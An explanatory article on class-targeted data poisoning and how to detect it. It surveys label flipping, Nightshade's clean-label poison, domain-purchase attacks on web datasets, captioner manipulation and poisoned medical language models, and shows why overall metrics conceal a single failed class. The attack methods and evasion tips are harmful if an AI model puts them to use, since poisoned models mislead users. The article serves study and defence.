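# Detecting class-targeted data poisoning in generative model training

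## What is class-targeted data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. In class-targeted data poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on one kind of thing and behave normally elsewhere. For example, an image generator learns what a dog looks like from pictures whose captions mention dogs. If an attacker puts "dog" captions on enough pictures of cats, the generator will draw a cat when a user asks for a dog, but it will still draw cars and castles as well as before. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that such attacks work on large text-to-image generators.

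A class is a group of examples that share a label, such as "truck" in a set of labelled photographs. The counterpart in captioned data is a concept, which is a thing or style named in captions and prompts, such as "dog" or "cubism".

### What a model takes from labels and captions

A classifier sorts inputs into classes by assigning a probability to each class. For each training example, the training algorithm computes a loss, which grows as the probability of the labelled class shrinks, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The algorithm doesn't check whether the label is correct. If a thousand photographs of trucks are labelled "car", it reduces the loss by training the model to classify similar pictures as cars.

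A text-to-image model learns from pairs of images and captions. Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to an image, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and the caption. Over many pairs, it learns which visual features go with which words. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt.

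A classifier predicts a label from an image, while an image generator produces an image from a caption, so mislabelled examples end up in different places. An attacker who wants a classifier to fail on trucks mislabels pictures of trucks, so the poisoned examples are under "car" or some other wrong label. An attacker who wants a generator to fail on "dog" needs pictures of something else with captions that say "dog". Captioning pictures of dogs as "cat" would instead damage the generator's images of cats.

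### Classes come with a list, concepts do not

A labelled dataset has a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten, and every image belongs to exactly one. Anyone can pull out all the images labelled "truck", count and inspect them, and measure how often a model classifies trucks correctly.

Captions don't come with such a list, so researchers have to define the concepts themselves. One caption may name a dog, a sofa and a style of painting, while another, for a picture of a dog, may give only the dog's name. Shan and colleagues used the nouns in the captions of a large image dataset, which had a vocabulary of 22,833 words. Even then, a word in a caption is weaker evidence of what an image shows than a label is. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) gives the example of a caption that contains "basketball" but describes a hoop with no net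 on the side of a house. An attack on one concept, such as "dog", can also damage related ones, such as "puppy" and "wolf".

A check that starts from "all the examples of dogs" is straightforward on a labelled dataset. On captioned data, someone must first decide what counts as an example of a dog, and the check misses any poisoned examples that rule excludes.

### What the attacker wants

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these availability attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning; other authors call them "indiscriminate" or "untargeted". One simple method is label flipping, or giving training examples the wrong labels, though it may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to degrade the whole model. According to NIST, developers can usually detect the damage by monitoring their standard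 performance metrics.

Other attackers target a single input, such as one photograph they want the model to misclassify. Much of the literature uses "targeted poisoning" only for this kind of attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes such attacks as insidious because the model fails on the chosen input while its overall performance barely changes.

A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. NIST traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. A backdoor attacker has to control the later input as well as the training data, and testers won't see the fault unless they happen to use the trigger. Class-targeted poisoning has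 no trigger, so if the targeted class is dogs, every user or tester who asks for a dog encounters the fault.

Subpopulation attacks target data that share some property. In the example from *(A)iSpy* (2026), the attacker wants a model to classify green cars as birds but stay accurate on everything else. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) defines the subpopulation with a filter function that returns 1 for its members and 0 for all other data. The attacker tries to reduce the model's accuracy as much as possible on members and as little as possible on other data, without needing to know any particular test input in advance. Class-targeted poisoning is the special case in which the filter depends only on the label, so it would select all cars regardless of colour.

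Zhao and Lao's *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* formulates an attack on image classifiers that ruins accuracy on one "victim" class while preserving it on the others. They consider this harder than making the model assign every input to one class, because poison made from a single class also changes how the model classifies the others. To counter this effect, they add specially adjusted images from the remaining classes, with correct labels.

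Three measures describe the outcome of such an attack:

- Overall accuracy is the share of all test examples a model gets right, whatever their class.
- Per-class accuracy is the share of one class's test examples that it gets right.
- Attack success rate is the share of outputs for the targeted class that are wrong in the way the attacker wanted. A generator that answers "dog" with a grey blur has failed, but the blur does not count as a success for an attacker who wanted cats.

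Papers use different names for the attacked class, which can confuse anyone comparing them. Zhao and Lao call it the "victim class". Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), the documentation of a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, uses "source class" for the attacked class and "target class" for the wrong answer the attacker wants. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) use "target concept" for the attacked concept and "reference concept" for what the model draws in its place.

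### Dirty-label and clean-label poison

A dirty-label poison is an example whose label or caption visibly contradicts its content, such as a picture of a cat captioned as a dog. A person can see the mismatch, and software may also catch it with an alignment score, a pretrained model's measure of how well a caption matches an image.

A clean-label poison is a training example that looks correctly labelled to a person but leads the model to learn a wrong association. *SAGE* (2026) lists feature collision among the representative attacks of this type. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image and adjusts its pixels slightly until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a different, chosen input. Training on the adjusted image then makes the model more likely to give the chosen input the wrong label. For generators, Wu and colleagues describe a picture of a cat,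 captioned "cat", that carries hidden features of a statue. The attacker must know something about the feature space of the model being trained, and Wu and colleagues expect poison computed for one model to have little effect on another.

Many papers classify poisoning attacks by what the attacker can change. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for instance, clean-label attacks modify only an example's features, and label-flipping attacks modify only its label. For detection, whether the content and label of the finished example appear to match matters more, and the two criteria can classify the same attack differently. An attacker who replaces the image paired with an accurate caption has not changed the label, but anyone could see that the new image doesn't match the caption.

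### Who can write to the data

Annotators have the most direct access because they write the labels. NIST notes that language models may also rely on large numbers of people for instruction tuning (training on example requests and responses) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. After annotation, an insider with write access to the stored dataset can change labels in bulk.

Attackers can also change labels through the training software. *(A)iSpy* describes a malicious module that looks up the number for "bird" in the program's list of classes and overwrites the label of every green car with that number. If the module does this only in the computer's memory, the stored files keep their correct labels, so auditing them won't reveal the change. NIST also mentions an attack that can lower accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the randomness used in training, without changing the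 data, so poor accuracy on a class doesn't prove that the data was poisoned.

Outsiders can tamper with datasets gathered from the web. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Whoever owns a linked domain at the time of download controls which images the user receives from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that many domains in such lists had expired and that anyone could buy them. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. Across the ten datasets they examined, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

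An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, but can choose which domains to buy based on their captions. To attack the class "dog", the attacker would buy domains whose pictures have captions about dogs and then serve pictures of cats. Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's moderators revert most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshots that model developers download are taken on a predictable schedule, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently.

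A newer way to poison a generator is to attack the model that captions its training images. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found no usable documentation of the training data for three. Among the rest, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained on captions written by vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text about it. Recaptioning defeats ordinary dirty-label poison, because the captioning model replaces the false caption with a correct one. But an attacker can fool the captioning model itself. Wu and colleagues changed images imperceptibly so that the captioning model described, for example, a statue as a cat. The resulting pair acts as dirty-label poison even though the attacker never wrote a caption. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classifies this as an indirect attack, one that goes through a component upstream of the generator.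 Since several generators may rely on the same captioning model, one set of altered images could affect them all.

It is uncertain how often class-targeted poisoning happens outside a laboratory. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset. NIST lists a case from computer security that is close to class-targeted poisoning, in which attackers submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform so that VirusTotal would misclassify that family. Because many people could have altered the data, an investigator would want each example's provenance, the record of where it came from and what anyone has done to it since.

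### Counting what a detector catches

The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set, though not all authors divide by the same total. In Armory, the setting for the fraction of poisoned data refers to the attacked class in one type of attack and to the entire dataset in another. If 1,000 examples in a dataset of a million are poisoned, the poison rate is 0.1% of the dataset, but if all of them are among the 5,000 examples that share a label, it is 20% of that class.

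Suppose a detector goes through this million and flags what it finds suspicious, with the following (invented) results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Poison recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. On average, a reviewer would have to open twelve flagged examples to find one that is poisoned.

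Precision this low can come from a respectable detector, because it depends on the poison rate. With recall r, false positive rate f and poison rate p,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

With the same detector, raising the poison rate to 5% increases precision to 83%, while lowering it to 0.01% reduces precision to below 1%. An attacker could have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60.

A developer can skip the review and delete every flagged example. Losing 1% of the clean data may be tolerable if the loss is spread evenly across classes. But that 1% is 9,990 examples, more than many classes contain, and if most of them come from one class, deleting them could harm the model on that class much as a poisoning attack would. Armory logs how many examples a filter removes from each class and compares the distribution of the filter's false positives across classes with that of the clean data.

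## Why can overall accuracy stay the same while one class fails?

Overall accuracy is an average of the per-class accuracies in which each class counts in proportion to its share of the test set. If class k makes up a share w_k of the test examples, and the model gets a fraction a_k of them right, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K.

Suppose an attack lowers the accuracy of class t from a_t to b_t and has no effect on the other classes. Overall accuracy then falls by w_t(a_t − b_t), where w_t is the class's share of the test set. Since b_t cannot be less than zero, the fall is at most w_t a_t, which is never more than w_t. Reducing accuracy to zero on a class that makes up 3% of the test set therefore lowers overall accuracy by at most 3 points, whatever the model or attack method.

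This bound applies only if the poison leaves the other classes unharmed. Overall accuracy can fall further if the poison also damages neighbouring classes, or may not fall if the model happens to improve on other classes. The bound depends on the class's share of the test set, so a developer who tests equal numbers from every class gives a rare class more weight than it had in training.

### A worked example

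If a test set has 1,000 classes with 50 images each, a model that classifies 80% of each class correctly gets 40,000 of the 50,000 images right. If an attack makes it misclassify every image of one class, it gets 40 fewer right, and overall accuracy drops from 80% to 79.92%.

That drop of 0.08 points is smaller than the standard error of the accuracy, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50,000), or about 0.18 points. A different sample of the same number of test images would give a slightly different accuracy. Testing the old and new models on the same images removes some of this noise, but retraining a network on the same clean data with a different random seed also changes some of its answers.

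A table of per-class accuracies would make the failure obvious, because one class would drop from 40 correct answers out of 50 to none. Detecting smaller drops requires more test images per class. The failure would also be obvious in the overall accuracy of a model with only ten equally common classes, because losing one would lower it by 8 points.

### Trucks labelled as cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, applied the same reasoning to a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings in six classes, from road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme changed the labels of some truck recordings to "car", trained a small neural network on the altered dataset, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. The attack succeeds each time the network classifies a truck test recording as a car.

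| Truck labels changed | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Changing 48 labels, or 0.5% of the dataset, made the network classify nearly every truck as a car, with no change in overall accuracy. Trucks make up 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points if the test set has the same proportions.

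The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks because 84.4% of the recordings are cars. A program that always answered "car" would score about 84%, only three points below the trained network.

It is also odd that overall accuracy didn't fall. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, misclassifying 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Perhaps the clean network recognised few trucks and misclassified the rest as buses or trams, or perhaps the poisoned network did better on other classes. The clean network's per-class accuracy would settle this, but Dahme doesn't report it.

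The last row of the table reports 192 changed truck labels, but according to the paper, the training set has only about 182 truck recordings. The percentages seem to refer to the whole dataset, including recordings held back for testing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a class can fail with no visible change in overall accuracy, but the bound is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment.

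Dahme also tried a backdoor, adding a small white square as a trigger to the spectrogram (the picture of the sound that the network receives) of each relabelled truck. The network misclassified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square. The 48 poisoned recordings were about 26% of the truck training data, and Dahme attributes the result to having too few clean recordings left for the network to learn what a truck sounds like. A backdoor aimed at a small class can therefore make the network fail on the whole class, and a tester could find that failure without knowing the trigger.

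### Damage to the other classes

An attacker who wants to stay within the bound has to avoid lowering accuracy on the other classes. Zhao and Lao tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the victim class and "airplane" as the wrong label. They updated a pretrained network on a small set of images, half of them poisoned. Before labelling a truck image "airplane", they adjusted its pixels to strengthen the features the network associated with trucks and weaken those it associated with airplanes. To fit such an image, the network has to broaden what it classifies as an airplane more than it would for an ordinary mislabelled truck.

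Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 points. Among the other classes, deer had the largest drop, at 5.27 points, and airplane accuracy rose by 7.07 points. Ordinary label flipping was much less effective at targeting trucks. Flipping only the labels of the truck images lowered truck accuracy by 8.01 points. Flipping the labels of all the poisoned images lowered truck accuracy by 18.42 points, but it lowered deer accuracy by 32.65.

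Even the successful attack would have been easy to notice, because overall accuracy fell by about 5.5 points when Zhao and Lao's figures are averaged over the ten classes. Zhao and Lao suggest periodically checking a model's accuracy or loss as a possible defence, and that would probably have worked here. They also attacked one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, by adding 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. The victim class lost 62 points, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. But they found it harder to protect the other classes when there were so many, so a developer watching overall accuracy might still notice the unintended damage to those classes.

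In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on groups smaller than a class. They measured the rise in the error rate on the attacked group, which they call "target damage", and on all other data, which they call "collateral damage". Their attacker can add training examples but can't see the existing ones or the trained model's parameters. The attacker picks a group from a separate dataset drawn from the same source as the training data, gives its members the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

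The attacker can pick the group using annotations, such as age and race in photographs of faces, or by training a similar network and clustering the images that it represents in similar ways. Clusters were nearly always easier to attack than annotated groups.

In one experiment, a large image classifier was fine-tuned on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus as many poisoned images as the attacked cluster had clean ones. For the five worst-hit clusters, about 181 poisoned images each lowered accuracy on the attacked cluster by an average of 61.6 points and on other images by an average of 1.3 points. A cluster of 181 images is about 0.7% of the data, so its failure would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point. Most of the overall drop would come from the other images, because they make up more than 99% of the data. Using clusters from a different network architecture reduced the drop on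 the attacked cluster to about 16 points.

They also tested the attack on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. With two poisoned reviews for every clean one in the targeted group, target damage averaged 30.3 points over the five worst-hit groups, and collateral damage never exceeded 1 point.

### When no algorithm can tell the poison from the clean data

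Jagielski and colleagues proved that some learning algorithms have no defence against these attacks. The proof assumes that the data consists of separate groups and that the algorithm is given each example's group. For each group, the algorithm chooses whichever of two labels gives fewer errors on that group's training data alone.

The attacker copies the smallest of the k groups, which has at most n/k of the n training examples, and adds the copy to the training data with its labels reversed. The algorithm then has equally good evidence for both labels and cannot tell which set is genuine. If the smallest group makes up a share s of the underlying data, fewer than 2sn poisoned examples are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−sn/2). With 1,000 training examples and a group that makes up 1% of the data, this upper bound is 20 examples.

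Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that real networks don't keep groups so separate. Some groups resisted the attack, and none fell to zero accuracy even when the poison outnumbered the clean examples two to one. The proof also covers only defences that involve no human judgment. Someone with a carefully labelled test set could detect the failure if they knew which groups to test. When the poisoning targets a class in a labelled dataset, they do know, because the groups are the dataset's classes.

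Automatic defences gave mixed results in these experiments. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly removes the training examples with the highest loss and retrains the model. It reduced target damage on one group of faces from 48 points to about zero, but on another group damage rose from 24 points to 26. Once a model has learned the wrong label for a group, the correctly labelled examples can have the highest loss, so TRIM removes them and keeps the poisoned ones.

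### Which groups and models are most vulnerable

Some groups are much easier to poison than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied this with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They estimated how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to make the classifier misclassify half of a group. In one synthetic dataset with well-separated classes, the number ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the size of the clean training set, depending on the group.

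Groups tended to be easier to attack when a model could fail on them while staying nearly as good everywhere else. Neither the group's size nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty. To measure how much worse a model had to get, Rose and colleagues generated models that misclassify at least half of the group, chose the one with the lowest loss on the clean data, and subtracted the clean model's loss. This difference also predicted difficulty on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income from census records, where they attacked 2,736 groups.

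Relying on overall scores is risky. The difference in loss on all the clean data is close to what a developer would monitor, so the groups that are easiest to poison tend to be those whose failure changes the overall score least.

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on neural networks of different sizes and found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. With two poisoned examples for every clean one in the targeted group, target damage was 89% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on the Adult dataset, 45% higher on a set of internet comments and 22% higher on photographs of celebrities. They attribute this to larger models' ability to memorise a small group's labels without changing how they treat similar examples outside it.

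The gap between models was widest for medium-sized groups. Poisoning one such group, 314 non-toxic comments annotated as relating to Buddhists, lowered the smallest language model's accuracy on the group by 2 points and a larger model's by 82. Damage to the largest groups was about equal in all models, and damage to the smallest was slight, averaging 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. Failures in small groups are harder to see in overall accuracy, but in these experiments they were also harder to cause. Some rare classes are still vulnerable, since Dahme's trucks had only about 182 training recordings.

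Rose and colleagues found no such effect of group size, but they used linear models and measured how much poison was needed to reach a fixed error rate. Gupta and colleagues instead added poison in proportion to the group's size and measured the damage.

### Scores for image generators

An image generator has no single correct output for a prompt, so developers can't count right answers as they do for a classifier. A common alternative is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A pretrained image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. FID compares the averages of these features, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which describe how the features vary together:

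FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better, and FID is zero when both the averages and the covariances match.

Suppose a share w of the test prompts ask for dogs, and a poisoned generator draws cats instead. The average features of the generated images then move by w times the difference between the average cat and the average dog. FID's first term squares the distance between the generated and real averages, so for an otherwise perfect generator it rises by only w² times the squared difference between cats and dogs. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a dog, w² is one in a million. Real generators start with an FID above zero, so the change is more nearly proportional to w, and FID can even improve.

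FID also doesn't depend on which prompt produced which image. A poisoned generator could draw cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat". If the test set has equal numbers of both prompts, the full set of images still has the same mix of animals. As long as the cats and dogs look as good as before, FID stays about the same even though both concepts have failed completely.

The mean alignment score compares each image with its own prompt, but it is a weighted average like overall accuracy, so a class's share of the prompts similarly limits how much its failure can lower the mean. In a hypothetical example, if one prompt in a thousand asked for a dog and the score for those prompts fell from 0.30 to 0.15, the mean would fall by 0.00015.

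Both scores also depend on the choice of prompts. A classifier's test set normally includes every class, but a set of test prompts may not mention the poisoned concept. In that case, the poison affects the scores only if it also damages concepts that the prompts do mention. Overall scores become more useful when an attacker poisons many concepts at once, because the damage adds up.

### Benchmarks for language models

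Language model benchmarks usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly, so they can also hide failure on one topic. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They trained one clean and six poisoned small language models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 31 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fake articles with false claims about chosen medical concepts made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training data.

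To measure the harm, the researchers prompted the models with phrases such as a concept's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. They also ran two general language benchmarks and several medical ones. The poisoned models produced more harmful medical text than the clean model but performed about as well on the benchmarks.

Overall accuracy can stay the same partly because a benchmark may have few questions on each topic. For one of their benchmarks, Alber and colleagues used 4,183 questions from MedMCQA, a collection that covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics. That is about two questions per topic, so a model could be wrong about a whole topic and its score would barely change. The small size of the models may also have contributed. A model with 1.3 billion parameters may do little better than guess on professional medical exams,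 in which case poisoning could not lower its score much.

The same pattern can arise without any poisoned data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They tested 1,025 false facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

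Alber and colleagues propose checking each medical statement a model produces against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between medical concepts. GPT-4 first breaks the text into triplets, each made up of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "drug treats disease". A smaller model then looks for matching triplets in the graph, allowing for synonyms, and the system flags statements without a match as possibly harmful. Because the graph lists only positive relationships, the system needs a separate step to detect negative statements, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke".

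The system checks each statement separately, so a false claim about one topic isn't averaged with correct claims about others. But how well this works depends on how much the graph covers. The main version had 416,302 triplets drawn from medical research papers. A standard medical vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health, tried as a substitute, contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships in the test, so the system would have flagged most correct statements as well.

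## How do wrong captions change what an image generator draws for one concept?

What a text-to-image model draws for "dog" depends mostly on the training images whose captions mention dogs. To change those drawings, an attacker mainly has to outweigh these images rather than the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues built their attack on this fact. They use "concept sparsity" to mean that any one concept appears in only a tiny share of even a very large dataset.

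### How rare one concept is

Shan and colleagues measured concept sparsity in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million captioned images and, at the time, the most common open dataset for training image generators. They counted every noun in the captions as a concept and found that more than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of the image-caption pairs. Words that people often use in prompts are also rare in the dataset. The table shows five of the ten words they picked from common prompts to Midjourney, a commercial generator. The numbers of pairs are calculated from the percentages.

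| Concept | Share of pairs | Number of pairs | Share including related concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 1.69% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 1,020,000 | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 0.104% |
| anime | 0.027% | 162,000 | 0.036% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,000 | 0.012% |

The last column also includes pairs that mention a related concept, such as "puppy" for "dog". Shan and colleagues identified related concepts with CLIP, a pretrained model that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted two concepts as related if the distance between their lists was under 4.8, a threshold based on measurements of synonyms. Even with related concepts included, more than 92% of concepts each account for less than 0.2% of the pairs.

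A concept that appears in 0.04% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs has 240,000 training examples. Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has thousands, which may be true of obscure nouns. Whether a few hundred poisoned images can outweigh 240,000 pairs depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Why wrong captions compete only with clean pairs for the same concept

For a noisy image x_t with noise level t and caption c, a diffusion model's loss is the squared difference between the added noise, ε, and the model's estimate of it, ε̂:

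loss = ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c)‖².

A squared loss is smallest when the estimate equals the average of the possible answers. Here, that is the average over the training pairs that have this caption and could have produced this noisy image. Suppose a model treated every caption separately, and the caption "dog" came with n pictures of dogs and m pictures of cats. A perfectly trained model would then draw a cat for a share

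m / (n + m)

of the requests for a dog. Pictures of cars and castles don't appear in this formula, so adding another hundred million of them would not dilute the poison.

Real models use the same parameters for many captions, so clean pictures of puppies also help preserve what the model draws for "dog". Shan and colleagues tested this on 15 objects of varying rarity. Rarer objects were easier to attack. An object's share of the training pairs predicted the difficulty of an attack better when it included pairs for related concepts than when it counted only pairs with the object's name.

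The formula also does not account for the order of training. A developer who updates an existing model usually trains it only on new pairs, so the old clean pairs affect the updated model only through what it had already learned from them.

### The dirty-label experiment

Shan and colleagues first tried plain dirty-label poison. They attacked 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) on four generators that were current in 2023. They trained one, LD-CC, from scratch on a million pairs from the Conceptual Captions dataset. They took pretrained versions of the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on the poison and 100,000 pairs from LAION (their appendix gives 50,000). Many developers update models this way because training from scratch is expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train.

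To measure success, they asked each poisoned model for the attacked concept and had a CLIP-based classifier assign every image to one of the known objects or styles. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose anything but the requested concept. This is looser than the attack success rate defined earlier, since a picture of a bus would count even if the attacker wanted cats. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time by this measure. In a separate study, 185 people rated how well the images matched the prompts.

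| Model | Clean pairs per concept | 500 poisoned pairs | 750 poisoned pairs | 1,000 poisoned pairs |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| LD-CC, trained from scratch | 2,260 | 77% (people: 82%) | not given | 92% (people: 98%) |
| Three pretrained models | 986,000 | weak effect in SDXL sample images | 85% | over 90% |

The clean-pair counts are averages and include pairs for related concepts. For LD-CC, the formula above gives 18% wrong images for 500 poisoned pairs and 2,260 clean ones, but 77% were wrong according to the classifier. The gap may come partly from counting pairs for related concepts as clean pairs for the attacked one, and partly from the loose definition of success.

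For the pretrained models, the ratio was far more lopsided, at 750 poisoned pairs to 986,000 clean ones, but the models had been trained on those clean pairs before the attack began. If the 100,000 new pairs had about the same mix of concepts as the 600 million old ones, they included only about 160 clean pairs for a typical attacked concept. The poisoned pairs would have outnumbered these by more than four to one. The experiment shows how easily an update can overwrite what a model learned earlier. The same 750 pairs might have little effect if mixed with a million clean ones in a single training run.

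Styles were easier to attack than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style affects the whole image, while an object takes up only part of it.

### How Nightshade hides the wrong concept

Shan and colleagues next developed Nightshade, an attack that uses clean-label poison. The images it uses to poison "dog" show dogs, but they are altered so that the generator learns from them as if they showed cats.

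This works because most image generators learn from an image's features, a shorter list of numbers that a feature extractor computes from the pixels. The generator learns which features go with which captions. Nightshade slightly changes a photograph of a dog to move its features close to those of a cat, while limiting how different the photograph looks to a person. The generator then learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

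Shan and colleagues attribute Nightshade's strength to consistency. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose, background and caption, so the changes they make to the model's parameters partly cancel out. Nightshade's captions focus on the attacked concept and its images all resemble typical examples of the same wrong one, so their effects add up. The hidden changes to the images don't explain why so few are enough. Shan and colleagues also built poison with Glaze, their earlier tool for protecting artists' styles from imitation, which alters images in a similar way, and needed about 800 images, roughly as many as with plain wrong captions.

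With 50 Nightshade images, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time. On SDXL, the average success rate was 85% with 100 images and 96% with 200. Even when a model poisoned with fewer images drew the right concept, the picture was often incoherent (a dog with six legs, for example), which the success rate does not measure. Participants judged only 40% of the pictures that showed the right concept to be usable after 25 poisoned images, and 20% after 50.

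The attack also worked with more elaborate prompts. Shan and colleagues wrote over 300 prompts for each concept, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest or in the style of Van Gogh, and the attack had success rates of 89–91% with 200 poisoned images. A tester can therefore expect a simple prompt such as "a photo of a dog" to reveal the fault.

The change is also visible inside the model. Cross-attention layers in image generators link each word of a prompt to regions of the image. Researchers can draw these links as a map that is brightest where the image relates most strongly to the word. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Ding, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 image-caption pairs, 200 of them poisoned to make "bird" produce a chandelier. The map for "bird" then showed the outline of a chandelier. In another model, poisoned to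 make "fish" produce a bicycle, the map for "bird" still showed a bird.

### Spread to related concepts

Poisoning "dog" also damages "puppy", "husky" and other nearby concepts, so users can't avoid the fault by rewording their prompts. Shan and colleagues measured this spread in SDXL, grouping 2,000 concepts by their distance from the poisoned concept in CLIP's text representation.

| Distance from the attacked concept | Concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
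|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (the attacked concept) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

A tester who never tries "dog" could still find the problem by trying one of the 18 concepts within a distance of 6. But an average over all 2,000 concepts would hardly show it. With 200 poisoned images, the model would fail on about 6.6% of requests spread evenly over the concepts, compared with 5% if every concept failed as rarely as the most distant ones.

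Poisoning a concept can damage related concepts even when they are far apart in CLIP's representation. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of "dragon". It damaged pictures for the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan" too, which names an artist known for fantasy art but not the style itself. In a larger test with 195 artists, poisoning an art style with 200 images gave success rates of at least 91% on prompts that named only an artist who worked in that style. Someone checking for damage to a style should therefore test its artists as well as its synonyms.

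Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, found a similar spread in a different attack. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on hateful cartoons captioned "a photo of a cat". With 20 cartoons, the model also drew images resembling the cartoons for "dog", "truck" and "airplane". They measured how closely the model connects two concepts by comparing the images the clean model draws for each. The effect was weaker for concepts whose images looked less like those of cats.

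This attack clearly worsened an overall score. For one cartoon, FID on ordinary prompts rose from 40.4 to 91.9. The attacker controlled the fine-tuning and used no clean images, so nothing in the new data helped preserve the other concepts. That probably explains why the damage spread to trucks, while unrelated concepts stayed intact in Shan and colleagues' experiments.

Wu, Yu and colleagues then added one clean picture of a dog to the 20 cartoons. The fine-tuned model drew normal dogs, trucks and airplanes again, while "cat" still produced the cartoon. FID fell to 49.4, and for another cartoon it fell to within 0.03 of the clean model's score. So an attacker can limit the spread by adding one clean picture, and a tester can't rely on damage to neighbouring concepts to reveal an attack.

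### The effect of more clean data

Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the clean data, averaging 2% of the clean pairs related to the attacked concept. They measured this only on LD-CC, which takes eight days to train on one graphics processor.

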